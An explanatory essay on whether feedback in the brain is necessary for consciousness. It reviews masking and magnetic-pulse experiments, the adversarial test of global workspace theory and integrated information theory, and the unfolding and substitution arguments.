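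### Can a pulse separate forward signals from feedback?

It is much harder to know what a pulse has interrupted when people view ordinary pictures. If a pulse at 100 milliseconds stops only feedback, it should make a picture invisible but leave priming intact, because priming also occurs with masked pictures. Jacobs and Sack tested this by replacing the mask with a pulse. Pulses 80 to 100 milliseconds after the first picture made it harder to recognise but also reduced priming, so they had apparently weakened the forward signal.

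A follow-up tested a wider range of pulse times, from 80 milliseconds before the picture to 300 milliseconds after it, in 20-millisecond steps. Pulses impaired recognition, reported awareness and priming at similar times. No late pulse impaired awareness alone, though recurrent processing theory seems to imply that some should. Jacobs and Sack suggest that local feedback may follow the forward signal so closely that 20-millisecond steps missed the gap. They cite a study by Boehler and colleagues in which awareness-related activity in V1 came only 11 milliseconds after higher visual areas first responded. If so, the theory could still be right, but a pulse would be unlikely to stop the feedback without also affecting the forward signal.

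Allen, Viola and colleagues (2020) ran a larger experiment with hypotheses registered in advance, reported in *Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness*. Fifty people each completed 1,920 trials in which they looked for a faint arrow in visual noise. They said whether they had seen an arrow, whether they had seen anything at all, and which way the arrow pointed, guessing if necessary. In half the blocks, the researchers placed the coil where it had almost no effect on the brain. In the other half, people received a pulse 110 milliseconds after the display appeared, usually with another pulse either earlier (at 30 or 70 milliseconds) or later (at 150 or 190).

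Early pulses impaired both conscious detection and guesses about unseen arrows more than late pulses did. If the forward sweep supports unconscious processing and feedback supports conscious processing, early pulses should mainly have affected the guesses, and late pulses should mainly have affected seeing. The score for conscious detection, the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, was 0.06 lower with early pulses than with late ones. Guesses about unseen arrows were about 3 percentage points less accurate with early pulses, though this difference was less certain. In exploratory analyses, late pulses mostly changed how willing people were to say they had seen something. Allen and colleagues suggest that early activity may have more to do with perception, and later feedback with the decision to report.

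This result is compatible with Lamme's theory. Feedback depends on the forward signal, so an early pulse weakens both. The pulse at 110 milliseconds probably also disturbed feedback in every condition, which left less feedback for a late pulse to disrupt. The experiment counts against the simple view that disrupting early activity affects only unconscious processing, but it doesn't show that people can see without feedback.

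Taking Sperling's grid of letters as their model, Allen and colleagues also tried to measure experience without access. They counted how often people said they had seen the arrow but got its direction wrong, and found no difference between early and late pulses. But someone may get the direction wrong because the arrow seemed to point the other way, or because they said "yes" by mistake, so the measure may have little to do with experience without access.

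### Anaesthesia, sleep and brain injury

Masks and pulses stop an awake person from experiencing one particular thing, while anaesthetics remove consciousness more generally. In macaques, anaesthetics also seem to affect feedback more than forward signals. *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing* cites research in which general anaesthetics blocked feedback to V1 while sparing forward processing, and reduced two-way interactions across the cortex.

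Two very different ways of preventing perception have the same effect on V1, but drugs that cause unconsciousness also change much else in the brain. Loss of feedback might cause unconsciousness, result from it, or result from some other change that the drug produces. The animal research therefore supports a correlation between loss of feedback and unconsciousness, and makes it more plausible that feedback is necessary for consciousness, but doesn't establish that it is. Using more selective interventions in mice and monkeys, researchers have found that feedback from higher areas contributes to the perception of touch, smells and visual features, but the human evidence is mostly indirect.

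Even a selective intervention can give misleading results. Silencing one area may impair a behaviour because the area helps produce it, or because other areas temporarily malfunction without their usual input. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes a way to tell these apart in animals, using light to switch neurons off. Researchers silence the area briefly, keep it silent long enough that the animal may recover, and then return to brief silencing. If brief silencing no longer has any effect, the area probably played only a supporting role at the start. A single magnetic pulse to a human brain can't provide this check, so even the V5 result leaves some doubt about whether the return signal helps produce the experience or keeps V1 in a state where it can do so.

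Another method, the perturbational complexity index, measures how the whole cortex responds to a disturbance. Casali and colleagues introduced it in 2013. Researchers give the cortex a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response across the scalp. They turn the response into a pattern of ones and zeros over space and time, then calculate how compressible it is. The pattern compresses well if the response stays in one place or if the whole cortex responds in the same way. The index is high only when the disturbance spreads and has different effects in different places.

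Researchers use the index as a rough stand-in for φ. In Doerig and colleagues' summary of the findings, values are low in coma and deep sleep, intermediate in minimally conscious patients, and highest in people who are awake. They are also low under several anaesthetics. The index is useful for patients who can't communicate, because they don't have to look at anything, follow instructions or answer questions.

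The index is rather indirect evidence about feedback, though. It may fall because feedback loops stop working, but also because neurons go silent after the pulse or because long-distance signals of any kind die out. A branching network with only one-way connections could, in principle, also produce a complex response. The results support a correlation between consciousness and complex activity in the cortex, but they don't show that feedback causes that activity.

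Research on patients also depends on assumptions about who is conscious. Jacobs and Sack compare two studies of people diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, in which patients are awake but show no sign of awareness. In one, the patients' brains had intact forward processing but impaired feedback, which seems to support recurrent processing theory. In the other, researchers asked patients to imagine certain actions, and their brain activity was so similar to healthy people's that the researchers concluded the patients might be aware. The second study therefore questioned the diagnosis that the first had relied on to interpret brain activity. Lamme has proposed defining consciousness by recurrent processing, which would allow a brain scan to settle such cases. But anyone who doubts that feedback is sufficient for consciousness has no reason to accept that definition.

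### Feedback for things people miss

To show that local feedback isn't sufficient for experience, researchers would need a case where it occurs without experience. The attentional blink may be one. When pictures flash by quickly, people who have just spotted one target often miss another that appears a fraction of a second later. The missed picture is as clear as the others, so the cause seems to be limited attention.

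*Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms* (2025) compared this effect with masking. People looked for an illusory triangle, which appears when the edges of separate shapes line up, even though the triangle's sides aren't drawn. To produce the illusion, the brain has to connect edges that are some distance apart, which researchers generally think takes feedback. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty so that people did equally badly in the two conditions. They then trained a computer to recognise, from electrical activity at the scalp, whether the edges lined up and whether the illusion was present.

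Forward processing was similar during masking and the attentional blink. But between 140 and 250 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the recordings carried more information about the aligned edges and the illusion during the blink than during masking. Local feedback apparently continued during the blink, even though people missed the triangle as often as they did during masking.

If people had no experience of the triangles they missed, this is good evidence for workspace theorists' view that local feedback isn't sufficient for consciousness. Lamme can say instead that people did experience them, but that the wider feedback needed for access failed. The recordings fit both interpretations. Equating performance ruled out one condition simply being harder, but it couldn't show whether people experienced the missed triangles.

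Tapia and Beck cite experiments in which features of stimuli that people never see continue to combine over hundreds of milliseconds. They think feedback probably maintains this information, and conclude that feedback is necessary for awareness but not sufficient. Here too, someone who separates experience from access can question whether people really had no experience of the stimuli.

*Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*, published in June 2026, shows that a late cue can make people aware of a masked word after the word's sensory trace has gone. This delay is puzzling if experience arises from local feedback loops shortly after the forward sweep. The finding fits better with a theory on which a word becomes conscious when the wider network gains access to it. But the cue might also revive activity in sensory areas, or give people access to something they had already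 briefly experienced.

### Attention, memory and report

Most experiments on conscious perception compare trials on which people say they saw something with trials on which they say they didn't. When people see a stimulus, they also tend to attend to it, remember it and prepare an answer. Feedback is involved in all of these processes, so it could differ between the two kinds of trial without contributing to the experience.

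Macknik and Martinez-Conde think the need to direct attention might by itself explain why the visual system has so many feedback connections. Boehler and colleagues found two changes in V1, one at about 110 milliseconds that went with awareness and one at about 220 milliseconds that went with attention. This gives some reason to doubt that attention is the whole explanation. If the two are generally separated in this way, early feedback can't be a side effect of the later attention. It could still reflect some other unconscious process that normally leads to seeing.

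*V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* reverses Lamme's view by proposing that forward signals arriving in the middle layer of V1 reflect what a person sees, while feedback reflects thinking about it. One argument is that mice lack counterparts of the higher visual areas that are supposed to send the feedback. That argument is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which feedback from higher areas contributed to perception in mice. But the proposal is a useful reminder that some brain activity can follow an experience rather than help produce it.

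To address these difficulties, some experiments use a no-report design, in which people look at stimuli without having to respond and researchers use other evidence to establish what they saw. This removes the brain activity involved in choosing and giving an answer, but other activity that normally accompanies perception can remain, since a person with no task may still notice a face, think about it and remember it later.

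### The adversarial test

The largest recent experiment took a step in this direction by including many pictures that people could ignore. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, whose design supporters of both theories agreed on with neutral researchers. They decided in advance which results would count against each theory, and the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

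Of the 256 participants, 120 had functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood flow, 102 had magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields outside the head, and 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. All of them viewed faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In some blocks they watched for a particular face and a particular object, and could ignore the letters and symbols. In others they watched for a particular letter and a particular symbol, and could ignore the faces and objects. A separate experiment with a surprise memory test confirmed that people had been conscious of the pictures they could ignore.

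Global workspace theory implied that the prefrontal cortex should carry information about what people saw and ignite briefly when a picture appeared and again when it vanished. IIT's supporters expected the relevant activity to be mostly towards the back of the cortex and to last as long as the experience. The theories also differed about which areas should synchronise their activity. The table summarises what Ferrante and colleagues found.

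| Question | IIT | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read out what people see? | Passed. Activity at the back of the cortex revealed category and orientation, and adding frontal activity didn't improve the result. | Mixed. Frontal activity revealed category but little or nothing about orientation. |
| Does activity follow the length of the experience as predicted? | Passed the agreed criteria, though information about a face's orientation faded within 0.5 seconds. | Failed. Frontal areas responded when a picture appeared but not when it vanished. |
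| Do the predicted areas synchronise? | Failed. Synchrony between early and higher visual areas was brief. | Failed on the agreed measure. An exploratory measure found the predicted link with frontal areas. |

Some of the passes look less impressive in detail. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex, only 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture was shown. Of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces, 8 showed the lasting response that IIT's supporters had predicted, while most showed only a short burst when the face appeared. This was enough to pass because the criteria only required such activity to exist somewhere in the region.

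Workspace theorists would find it hard to blame poor measurement for the failure to find the predicted response when a picture ended. None of 655 frontal electrodes showed the predicted response at both the start and the end, yet many responded strongly at the start, and electrodes elsewhere detected responses at the end. A person's experience clearly changes when a face disappears and leaves a blank screen, so the workspace should have registered the change. The weak information about orientation is also a problem for the theory, since people could presumably see which way a face was turned.

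IIT's failure matters most for the question about feedback. Its supporters had predicted that high-frequency activity in early visual areas would stay synchronised with activity in areas selective for faces or objects throughout the experience. The researchers instead found lower-frequency synchrony that lasted less than 0.75 seconds, most of which could be explained by both areas responding to the same picture. If the measurements were sensitive enough, the predicted synchrony isn't necessary for experience. But only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so the researchers may have missed it.

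The result doesn't refute the claim that experience needs some kind of feedback. Synchrony doesn't show which area is influencing which, and areas can influence each other without being synchronized. The brief connections between visual areas might be enough for Lamme's recurrent processing theory, which doesn't depend on IIT's prediction of sustained synchrony. Ferrante and colleagues say that Lamme's theory, like IIT, predicts that visual content will be found at the back of the cortex, but that many other theories do too.

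The passes are also weaker evidence than they may seem. Participants could see every picture clearly, so the experimenters never compared seen with unseen pictures. Sustained activity might therefore reflect processing of a picture that stays on the screen, whether or not anyone experiences it. The design was better suited to showing that a supposedly necessary mechanism was absent during experience than to showing that a mechanism was sufficient for experience. It also tested proposals about where and when the brain carries out the two theories' central processes, and those proposals could be revised without giving up the theories. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, from October 2026, argues that we learn more from the results about the limits of the measurements than about the theories.

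*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) has since described plans to test the theories in monkeys and mice. Animal experiments can record from individual neurons in places that human studies rarely reach, and can interfere with them more precisely. But researchers still have to infer what an animal experienced from its behavior. Doerig and colleagues also argue that no evidence of this kind, from animals or people, could show that experience depends on feedback.

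## Can feedback be removed without changing what a system does?

Most experiments on consciousness depend on what people say or which buttons they press. Suppose an engineer rebuilt someone's brain so that its signals ran only one way, and the rebuilt brain produced the same words and button presses. These experiments would give the same results for both brains. Doerig and colleagues argue that such rebuilding is always possible in principle. They conclude that theories that tie experience to feedback, including Lamme's theory and integrated information theory, are either false or outside science.

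### Unfolding a loop

A single unit with feedback can track whether it has received an odd or an even number of pulses. The unit starts at 0. At every tick it receives a 1 (a pulse) or a 0 (no pulse), and its next state is 1 if this input differs from its present state and 0 if the two match. A gate that compares two signals in this way is called an XOR gate. Given the inputs 1, 0, 1, the unit goes to 1, stays at 1 and returns to 0, which is correct because it has received an even number of pulses.

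Three XOR gates in a row give the same answer without a loop. The first gate compares the first input, 1, with a fixed 0 and passes on a 1. The second compares that 1 with the second input, 0, and also passes on a 1. The third compares this with the third input, 1, and gives 0. No gate affects an earlier one. The chain uses a separate gate for each step, whereas the single unit performs all three steps in turn.

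Doerig and colleagues call this unfolding. It requires more gates as the number of inputs grows, so a fourth input needs a fourth gate. *Neural network models and deep learning* (2019) gives the general rule that the one-way network needs a fresh copy of all the units for every time step it covers. If one step in a brain lasted a hundredth of a second, an hour would take 360,000 copies of its 86 billion neurons, or about 31 quadrillion neurons. And no finite row of gates could keep count of an endless stream of pulses, though the single unit could. For these reasons, *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) distinguishes recurrent networks that someone could realistically unroll from those that nobody could. But a human life is finite, so the number of units needed limits only what engineers can build, not what is possible in principle.

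Doerig and colleagues rely on a more general theorem that, given enough units, both feedforward and recurrent networks can approximate any ordinary input–output function as closely as one likes. As a practical example, they cite a purely feedforward network that played Atari video games better than people in 2013 and a recurrent network that did the same in 2015.

We can also add feedback without changing what a system does. Suppose we insert a device with a very high Φ into a feedforward network, where it scrambles the signals, and then add a one-way network that unscrambles them. The output stays the same, but Φ is now as high as the device makes it. Doerig and colleagues argue that, with the right device, we could build a network that reports seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it is experiencing the smell of ham.

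### False or untestable

The unfolding argument has four premises.

1. Scientists who study consciousness rely on physical measurements, which they base on people's reports of their experiences.
2. For every system with feedback there is a feedforward system with the same input–output function, and the other way round.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input–output function, unless it measures what goes on inside them.
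4. Brain activity can't serve as an indicator of consciousness from the outset, because its relation to consciousness is what scientists are trying to discover.

If an unfolded system describes its experiences just as a person would, a theorist who claims that experience needs feedback must either give up that claim or deny that the system is conscious. Nothing the system does can support the denial, since a conscious person would do the same. The only reason to believe it is the theory itself, and Doerig and colleagues regard this reasoning as circular.

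The argument also applies when only part of a brain is replaced. Surgeons might replace the parts that process sound with a one-way implant that receives and sends exactly the same nerve signals as the original tissue. The patient would still say that the drizzle of the rain was music to her ears. Doerig and colleagues extend the argument to direct brain stimulation, as in the experiments with magnetic pulses, because they count a pulse as one more input.

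They also explain the evidence that feedback accompanies conscious vision. Feedback lets a brain do a great deal with few neurons, which matters because the brain has to fit inside a skull. Feedback and measures like Φ may therefore be good signs of consciousness in human patients without being consciousness itself. This explanation fits the results from masking, magnetic stimulation and anaesthesia as well as Lamme's theory does, so those results don't support one over the other.

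Doerig and colleagues think the argument doesn't apply to functionalist theories. Their example is a global workspace without feedback, in which a row of layers copies information forward and other processes can read it from any layer. The information is then available throughout the system, which is all the theory requires if a workspace is defined by its function. If workspace theorists insisted on feedback itself, the argument would apply to their theory too.

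### A duplicate of the same size

Because unfolded systems are so large, someone who thinks Φ matters could reply that Φ may measure how efficiently a system does its work, and that the unfolded version lacks experience because it is so inefficient. To rule out this reply, Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, looked for one-way duplicates with exactly as many states as the original.

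Hanson and Walker started from the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, a 1965 result about automata. An automaton is a machine with a finite number of states and a rule that determines its next state from its present state and input. According to the theorem, a cascade of simpler automata, each affecting only later ones, can simulate any automaton. The cascade often needs more states than the original, but Hanson and Walker showed that for some systems it does not.

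Their simplest example has two units, each of which receives signals from both. The first is an AND gate, which comes on if both units were on one step earlier. The second is an OR gate, which comes on if at least one of them was. In the duplicate, the first unit copies its own previous state, and the second is still an OR gate that receives signals from both. So the second unit no longer affects the first.

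| Present state | Next state of the AND/OR pair | Next state of the COPY/OR pair |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 |

The two pairs' rules differ only in how the states are named. If we rename the first pair's state 01 as 11, and its state 11 as 01, we get the second pair's rules. For example, the step from 10 to 01 becomes a step from 10 to 11.

The renaming works because the original's two units either always match or always differ, depending on their starting states. The duplicate's first unit records whether the original's units differ. Since this never changes, the unit only has to copy its own state. The duplicate's second unit is always in the same state as the original's second unit.

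Hanson and Walker's general method is to look for such regularities. They divide a system's states into two equal groups so that all the states in a group lead to the same group. They then halve each group in the same way until every state is on its own. Each round of division supplies one unit of the duplicate.

Under the version of IIT current at the time, the AND/OR pair has a Φ above zero in every state and the COPY/OR pair has a Φ of zero. But both pairs go through the same pattern of states, and Hanson and Walker see no reason why relabelling should remove an experience. They propose that any measure of consciousness should be invariant under relabelling, giving the same value to any two systems whose states follow one another in the same pattern.

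Another of Hanson and Walker's examples suggests a reason to resist this. The original system has three interacting units, two XNOR gates and an XOR gate. (An XNOR gate comes on when its inputs match.) In the duplicate, one unit switches on and off by itself, a second copies its own state, and a third copies the second. The first unit has no connection to the other two. A measure that is unaffected by relabelling would therefore have to give the same result for a system in two separate pieces as for one whose parts all interact. Someone who thinks that one experience needs one physical thing beneath it will say that such a measure fails to detect what it was supposed to. Hanson and Walker can answer that the computation is what matters, but that is a functionalist premise, which their mathematics does not establish.

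### Units that feed themselves

The duplicates are not strictly feedforward, because some of their units still act on themselves. For example, the COPY unit's next state depends entirely on its own current state. Hanson and Walker removed only the feedback between units, whereas the three XOR gates had no feedback at all.

A single unit that acts on itself can score above zero, and *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* includes one that scores 0.04. By the 2023 definition, the COPY unit would lose one bit if noise replaced its signal to itself, so it would count as a very small complex. The supposedly unconscious duplicate would then contain a trace of experience, though that experience would not belong to the pair.

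By the 2023 definition, the original AND/OR pair scores zero in every state, just like its duplicate, so the example fails as a case against the current theory. When the AND unit is off, it stays off whatever the OR unit does, so cutting the connection from OR to AND changes nothing. When both units are on, the OR unit stays on whatever the AND unit does, so the connection from AND to OR can be cut without effect. In the remaining state, 10 (AND on, OR off), both connections matter, but no state leads to 10, so the pair in that state has no cause within itself.

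The three-unit example works better because an XOR or XNOR gate responds to a change in any one of its inputs, whatever the others are doing. Every cut therefore removes a connection that matters, and the original scores above zero in any state it can reach. Under the 2025 revision, though, it scores zero because its next state is certain. Adding some randomness would raise the score above zero again, but the relabelled duplicate would then violate IIT's assumption that the units' random changes are independent. In the AND/OR pair, for instance, a random flip of the second unit would change both units of the duplicate at once.

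However, IIT's proponents can accept the general point because, as Albantakis explains, they hold that consciousness depends on what a system is, not on what it does.

### Where one-way duplicates run out

Hanson and Walker concede that their method works only for computations with enough symmetry, and they know of no way to tell in advance which computations have enough. Some computations use the full capacity of a three-unit system, and no three-unit system can perform them without feedback.

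Some two-unit systems need feedback to behave as they do. Suppose a system of two binary units steps from state A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, while a fourth state, D, leads only to itself. Each unit's value divides the four states into two pairs, and a unit can run independently of the other only if states in the same pair always lead to states in the same pair. There are three ways to divide the states into pairs. Pairing A with B fails because they lead to B and C, which are in different pairs. The other two divisions fail in the same way, so each unit must affect the other.

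Adding more on/off units wouldn't help here. In a one-way arrangement, where units can act only on themselves and later units, each unit can at most double the length of the cycle set by those before it. Such a system can repeat every one, two, four or eight steps, but never every three. This limit doesn't apply to the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which allows components with more than two states. If we built a three-state component out of on/off units, those units would need feedback between them. Hanson and Walker infer from the theorem that every system with a Φ above zero has a feedforward counterpart with a Φ of zero, but the theorem doesn't establish this for systems of on/off units. To remove the feedback entirely, we have to unfold the system for a limited time, which makes it larger.

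We can always remove feedback by adding parts, and sometimes by rearranging the parts we have, but for some computations a system needs feedback to stay small or run indefinitely. Feedback therefore has a function, but this doesn't show that the function has anything to do with experience.

### Is the wiring only a label?

The duplicates differ more than the word "label" implies. In a circuit, 0 and 1 are voltages on particular wires. An engineer has to fit different gates and connections to change which voltages represent a state.

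*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (Hanson and Walker, 2020) illustrates this with an electronic tollbooth that lifts its barrier after a driver has inserted eight quarters. Hanson and Walker design two control circuits for it, each with three bits of memory, but only one has feedback between the bits. Both circuits have to use the same code, 000, for the state that lifts the barrier, because the motor responds only to that signal. A driver could not tell which circuit was installed, but a technician who opened the box would find different connections, and cutting a wire would have different effects.

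They distinguish three levels of description for such a machine. The most abstract gives only the pattern in which states follow one another. The next specifies which settings of which parts represent each state. The lowest specifies the logic gates. IIT's measure, Φ, depends on the middle level, so it is the same whether a circuit uses AND, OR and NOT gates or only NAND gates that compute the same functions.

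Hanson and Walker then accuse IIT's proponents of switching between levels. To test the theory, the proponents infer experience from sleep, waking and reports, which all belong to the abstract level. But when someone presents a duplicate that behaves the same way, they cite its wiring to deny that it is conscious. The duplicate has already falsified the theory if experience should be inferred at the abstract level. If experience should be inferred from the wiring, nothing could falsify the theory, because that inference would rely on the theory itself.

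The accusation assumes that behaviour must be equally good evidence in every system, but we don't usually treat evidence that way. A doctor who hears a patient say "my knee hurts" will believe that the patient is in pain, but will not believe it of a recording that plays the same words. The doctor is being consistent, because she knows how each sound was produced. This comparison gives IIT only limited support, because we can discount the recording without any theory of consciousness. We know that its words are a copy of what someone else said. We have no comparable reason to discount a one-way circuit that works out its own answers, unless we already believe that experience needs feedback.

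### Does the argument prove too much?

Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) object in *When philosophical nuance matters* that the unfolding argument would rule out functionalist theories too, because different algorithms, like different wiring, can produce the same behaviour. For example, a program could add 7 to its input and then subtract it again without changing its answers. Two programs can also sort the same list by different methods. In Block's thought experiment, a robot known as Blockhead holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table of everything a sensible person might say, instead of thinking about the question as a person would.

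Blockhead, a lookup table, gives the same answers as a person but seems not to broadcast information as a global workspace does. The workspace theorist therefore seems to face the same choice as Lamme. Either Blockhead is conscious and broadcasting isn't necessary, or it is not conscious and no response could show this. Usher and colleagues think that an argument that rules out so much of cognitive science must have a false premise. They note that feedback could count as part of a system's functional organisation.

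Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) had already answered their critics in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. They said that if a workspace is defined by its function, then the lookup table has one too. A theorem shows that a system could have the same inputs and outputs with or without feedback, but no theorem shows this for a workspace.

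This saves workspace theory but makes it much less interesting, because any two systems with the same behaviour would either both have a workspace or both lack one, and the theory would no longer be about how the brain handles information. Usher and colleagues say that it would amount to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is being disposed to behave in certain ways. Albantakis asks what behaviour would show that a lookup table contained a workspace, and nobody has supplied a criterion. Herzog and colleagues reject the charge of behaviourism, because they take subjective states seriously and use reports to learn about them. Even so, under their premises a researcher could not tell which of two algorithms with the same outputs went with experience.

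The objection shows that causal structure theories are in the same position as most of their rivals, but it doesn't give us a way to decide between them. Someone already doubtful about the field could accept that the argument excludes functionalism and conclude that we have no testable theory of consciousness.

### Looking inside

The third premise makes an exception for measurements of a system's internal workings. Neuroscientists routinely make such measurements, and they can see whether a brain has feedback. The premises therefore imply only that recurrent and unfolded systems can't be told apart without looking inside them.

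Interventions can also reveal the difference. Destroying the single pulse-counting unit after its second input loses the count, but destroying the first of the three XOR gates at the same moment leaves the answer correct, because that gate has already produced its output. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* makes a similar point about whole brains. Unfolded and recurrent systems match only while they start from the same conditions and run undisturbed, and the unfolded ones tend to diverge after interference. Doerig and colleagues could treat the interference as another input and unfold a larger system that responded correctly to it. This system would match the original's responses, but its parts would correspond even less closely to the original's parts.

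*Time consciousness* makes a related objection, that the argument treats time as a series of separate moments, with an input at one and an output at another. A brain that works continuously has no steps to copy into layers. But an engineer could use ever shorter steps and match a person's responses as closely as any instrument could measure. Continuity would defeat the argument only if experience depended on it directly, and that would be another hypothesis about internal structure that we could not test by observing behaviour.

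None of this refutes the fourth premise, since finding feedback in a brain does not by itself show that experience is present. But the premise only rules out using brain activity as an indicator *from the outset*. Researchers can start with reports, find which brain activity accompanies them, and then give that activity some weight where reports are missing or doubtful, as they already do with brain-injured patients. However, human brains always have both the feedback and whatever functions it performs, so the same observations support the theory that feedback matters and the theory that one of those functions does. Studying more ordinary brains won't show which theory is right.

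### What a person knows about her own experience

Albantakis thinks the argument overlooks another sort of evidence. A healthy adult who reports seeing red can check the report against her own experience. Everyone who studies consciousness can do the same, and so has some reason to trust such reports from similar people. If we replaced a person's brain with an unfolded one, we would still get the reports, but we would have no such assurance that they described an experience.

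Herzog and colleagues reply that science depends on measurement, and that nobody can measure first-person experience except through reports, brain activity and the relation between them. They also think IIT undermines its own starting point. If experience depends on causal structure and reports do not, experiences make no difference to what people say about them. People's descriptions of their experiences would then be untrustworthy, including those behind IIT's axioms. They call this position "dissociative epiphenomenalism" (epiphenomenalism is the view that experience has no effects).

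The reply makes a persuasive case against using private experience as a public test. If one researcher said that her experience confirmed IIT and another said that his refuted it, they would have to look for other evidence. Albantakis's point also can't show that an unfolded brain *lacks* experience, because the absence of a check is different from a check that finds no experience.

The charge that IIT makes experience powerless is weaker. A fire alarm's test button can set it off without smoke, but that doesn't show that smoke never sets it off. Similarly, an unfolded brain might say "I see red" without an experience, although in Mary's brain the structure that IIT identifies with her experience helps to produce those words. The duplicates do show that the words alone don't guarantee the experience. The network that reports a cat while experiencing the smell of ham is a harder case, since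 the experience plays no part in producing the report. IIT's defenders need some reason to think that human brains aren't like that. They can argue that a circuit that scrambles signals and then unscrambles them has no obvious evolutionary advantage, but this is an argument about biology, not something a person can discover by introspection.

### Testing in people first

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, propose to validate IIT first in people, where we are fairly confident about when and how consciousness changes, and then to extend it to newborn babies, other animals and machines. Usher and colleagues likewise want researchers to test theories on people rather than on systems very different from us. The evidence would include behaviour, brain activity and first-person experience.

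Sciences often extend theories in this way. Astronomers apply what they have learned about atoms on Earth to the interiors of stars, which nobody will visit. Similarly, we would accept a well-supported theory's prediction about an unfolded brain because of the evidence for the theory from other cases, so the unfolded brain would not refute it. This seems a good answer to the claim that causal structure theories must be either false or unscientific. Such theories can also fail tests in people, as IIT's prediction about sustained synchrony did in the adversarial test.

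Extending a theory of consciousness from humans to other systems is only as justified as our reasons for preferring it to other theories that fit the same human data. Astronomers can check their account of a star against its light, because a rival theory of atoms would usually predict different light. With an unfolded brain, a functionalist and a follower of Lamme predict the same responses and disagree only about whether there is any experience. To choose between them, we would have to compare how simple each theory is and how much it explains. Such comparisons are legitimate but seldom decisive, and people who begin with different views about consciousness tend to weigh them differently.

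Hoel (2025) raises a further problem in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*. If supporters of a theory dismiss contrary reports from every system except human beings, they are protecting it with an artificial restriction, and it is hard to distinguish a permissible experiment from a forbidden substitution. For example, a patient with the auditory implant would still be a human being with a mostly natural brain. Researchers would have to decide whether her reports about sound counted as human evidence, and IIT's supporters could hardly use IIT to make that decision.

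### From unfolding to substitution

Kleiner and Hoel turned the dispute into a general framework for testing theories of consciousness in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020). As Hoel describes it, a theory predicts an experience from data about a system's workings, and an experimenter infers an experience from the system's reports and behaviour. The theory passes a test when the prediction matches the inference.

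Replacing the system with another that behaves the same way leaves the inference unchanged. If the theory's prediction changes, at least one of its two predictions disagrees with the inference. If this happens for every possible result, the theory has failed before anyone runs an experiment. A theorist could avoid such failures by making predictions depend only on behaviour, but then prediction and inference could never disagree, and the theory would be trivial. Hoel's example is behaviourism, because if being conscious just is acting as if one were conscious, no observation could count against the theory.

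Hoel extends the dilemma to theories about programs. Every computable function has a shortest program that computes it. If a theory implies that this program and a longer one with the same outputs differ in consciousness, substituting one for the other falsifies the theory. If it implies that all programs for the function are the same in this respect, the choice of program makes no difference to consciousness and the theory is trivial. The proof still assumes that matching reports are equally good evidence in all the systems that produce them, so anyone who rejects that assumption for unfolded brains will reject it here too.

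Hoel mainly argues against the idea that language models are conscious, on the grounds that a lookup table could in principle replace one. He thinks this argument may not apply to people, because they learn continually. He calls a system static if the same input always produces the same output, apart from differences due to randomness or to changes that inputs didn't cause. A static system can't replace one that learns, and Hoel doesn't accept a substitute that receives the whole history along with each new input, because its inputs differ from those of the original system.

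This definition covers much more than learning. The unit that counts pulses isn't static, because an input of 1 turns it on the first time and off the second. A static table of responses to single inputs therefore couldn't replace it, though nobody would say it learns anything. If any kind of memory is enough to rule out a static substitute, Hoel has given no special reason to connect consciousness with learning. A feedforward network with delays isn't static either, because earlier inputs may still be passing through it when a new one arrives. Such a network can reproduce the unit's answers for a limited time, so the definition doesn't exclude every feedforward duplicate.

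*A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument*, a preprint from November 2025, focuses on recurrent networks whose connections change as they run. Brains are like this, since experience changes the strength of their synapses. A one-way network with fixed connections can't in general match such a system. Hoel points out that many of the proofs depend on limited resources and don't exclude an infinite static system that already contains every possible history. A finite system may be enough for a limited time, because we can treat the strength of each connection as part of the system's state and unfold it with everything else, though this makes the duplicate even larger.

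Unfolding a network whose connections change therefore takes more resources, but it is still possible. Changing connections weaken any version of the argument that assumes a fixed network. They also give researchers something to look for, because a difference in what a system has learned may affect its behaviour later even if it doesn't now, whereas a difference in feedback need never affect behaviour if the duplicate is large enough.

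## Which systems would be conscious if feedback were the test?

Someone who ties experience to feedback will conclude that an unfolded brain has no experience, whatever it says. The same test applies to every other system whose parts act on one another, including many that don't resemble people. We have fairly firm views about whether some of these systems are conscious, so we can also judge the test by its results for them.

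### Thermostats, reflexes and the cerebellum

A thermostat switches on a heater, the heater warms the room, and the warm room makes the thermostat switch the heater off. This is a standard example of feedback, but most of the loop lies outside the thermostat. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, model the device itself as two neurons in a row, one that senses the temperature and one that controls the heater. A theory that counts only internal loops can exclude this thermostat. Many real thermostats are harder to exclude because they have internal feedback, though only one bit of it. For example, a thermostat that switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21 has to stay as it is in between, so at 20 degrees its state depends on its previous state.

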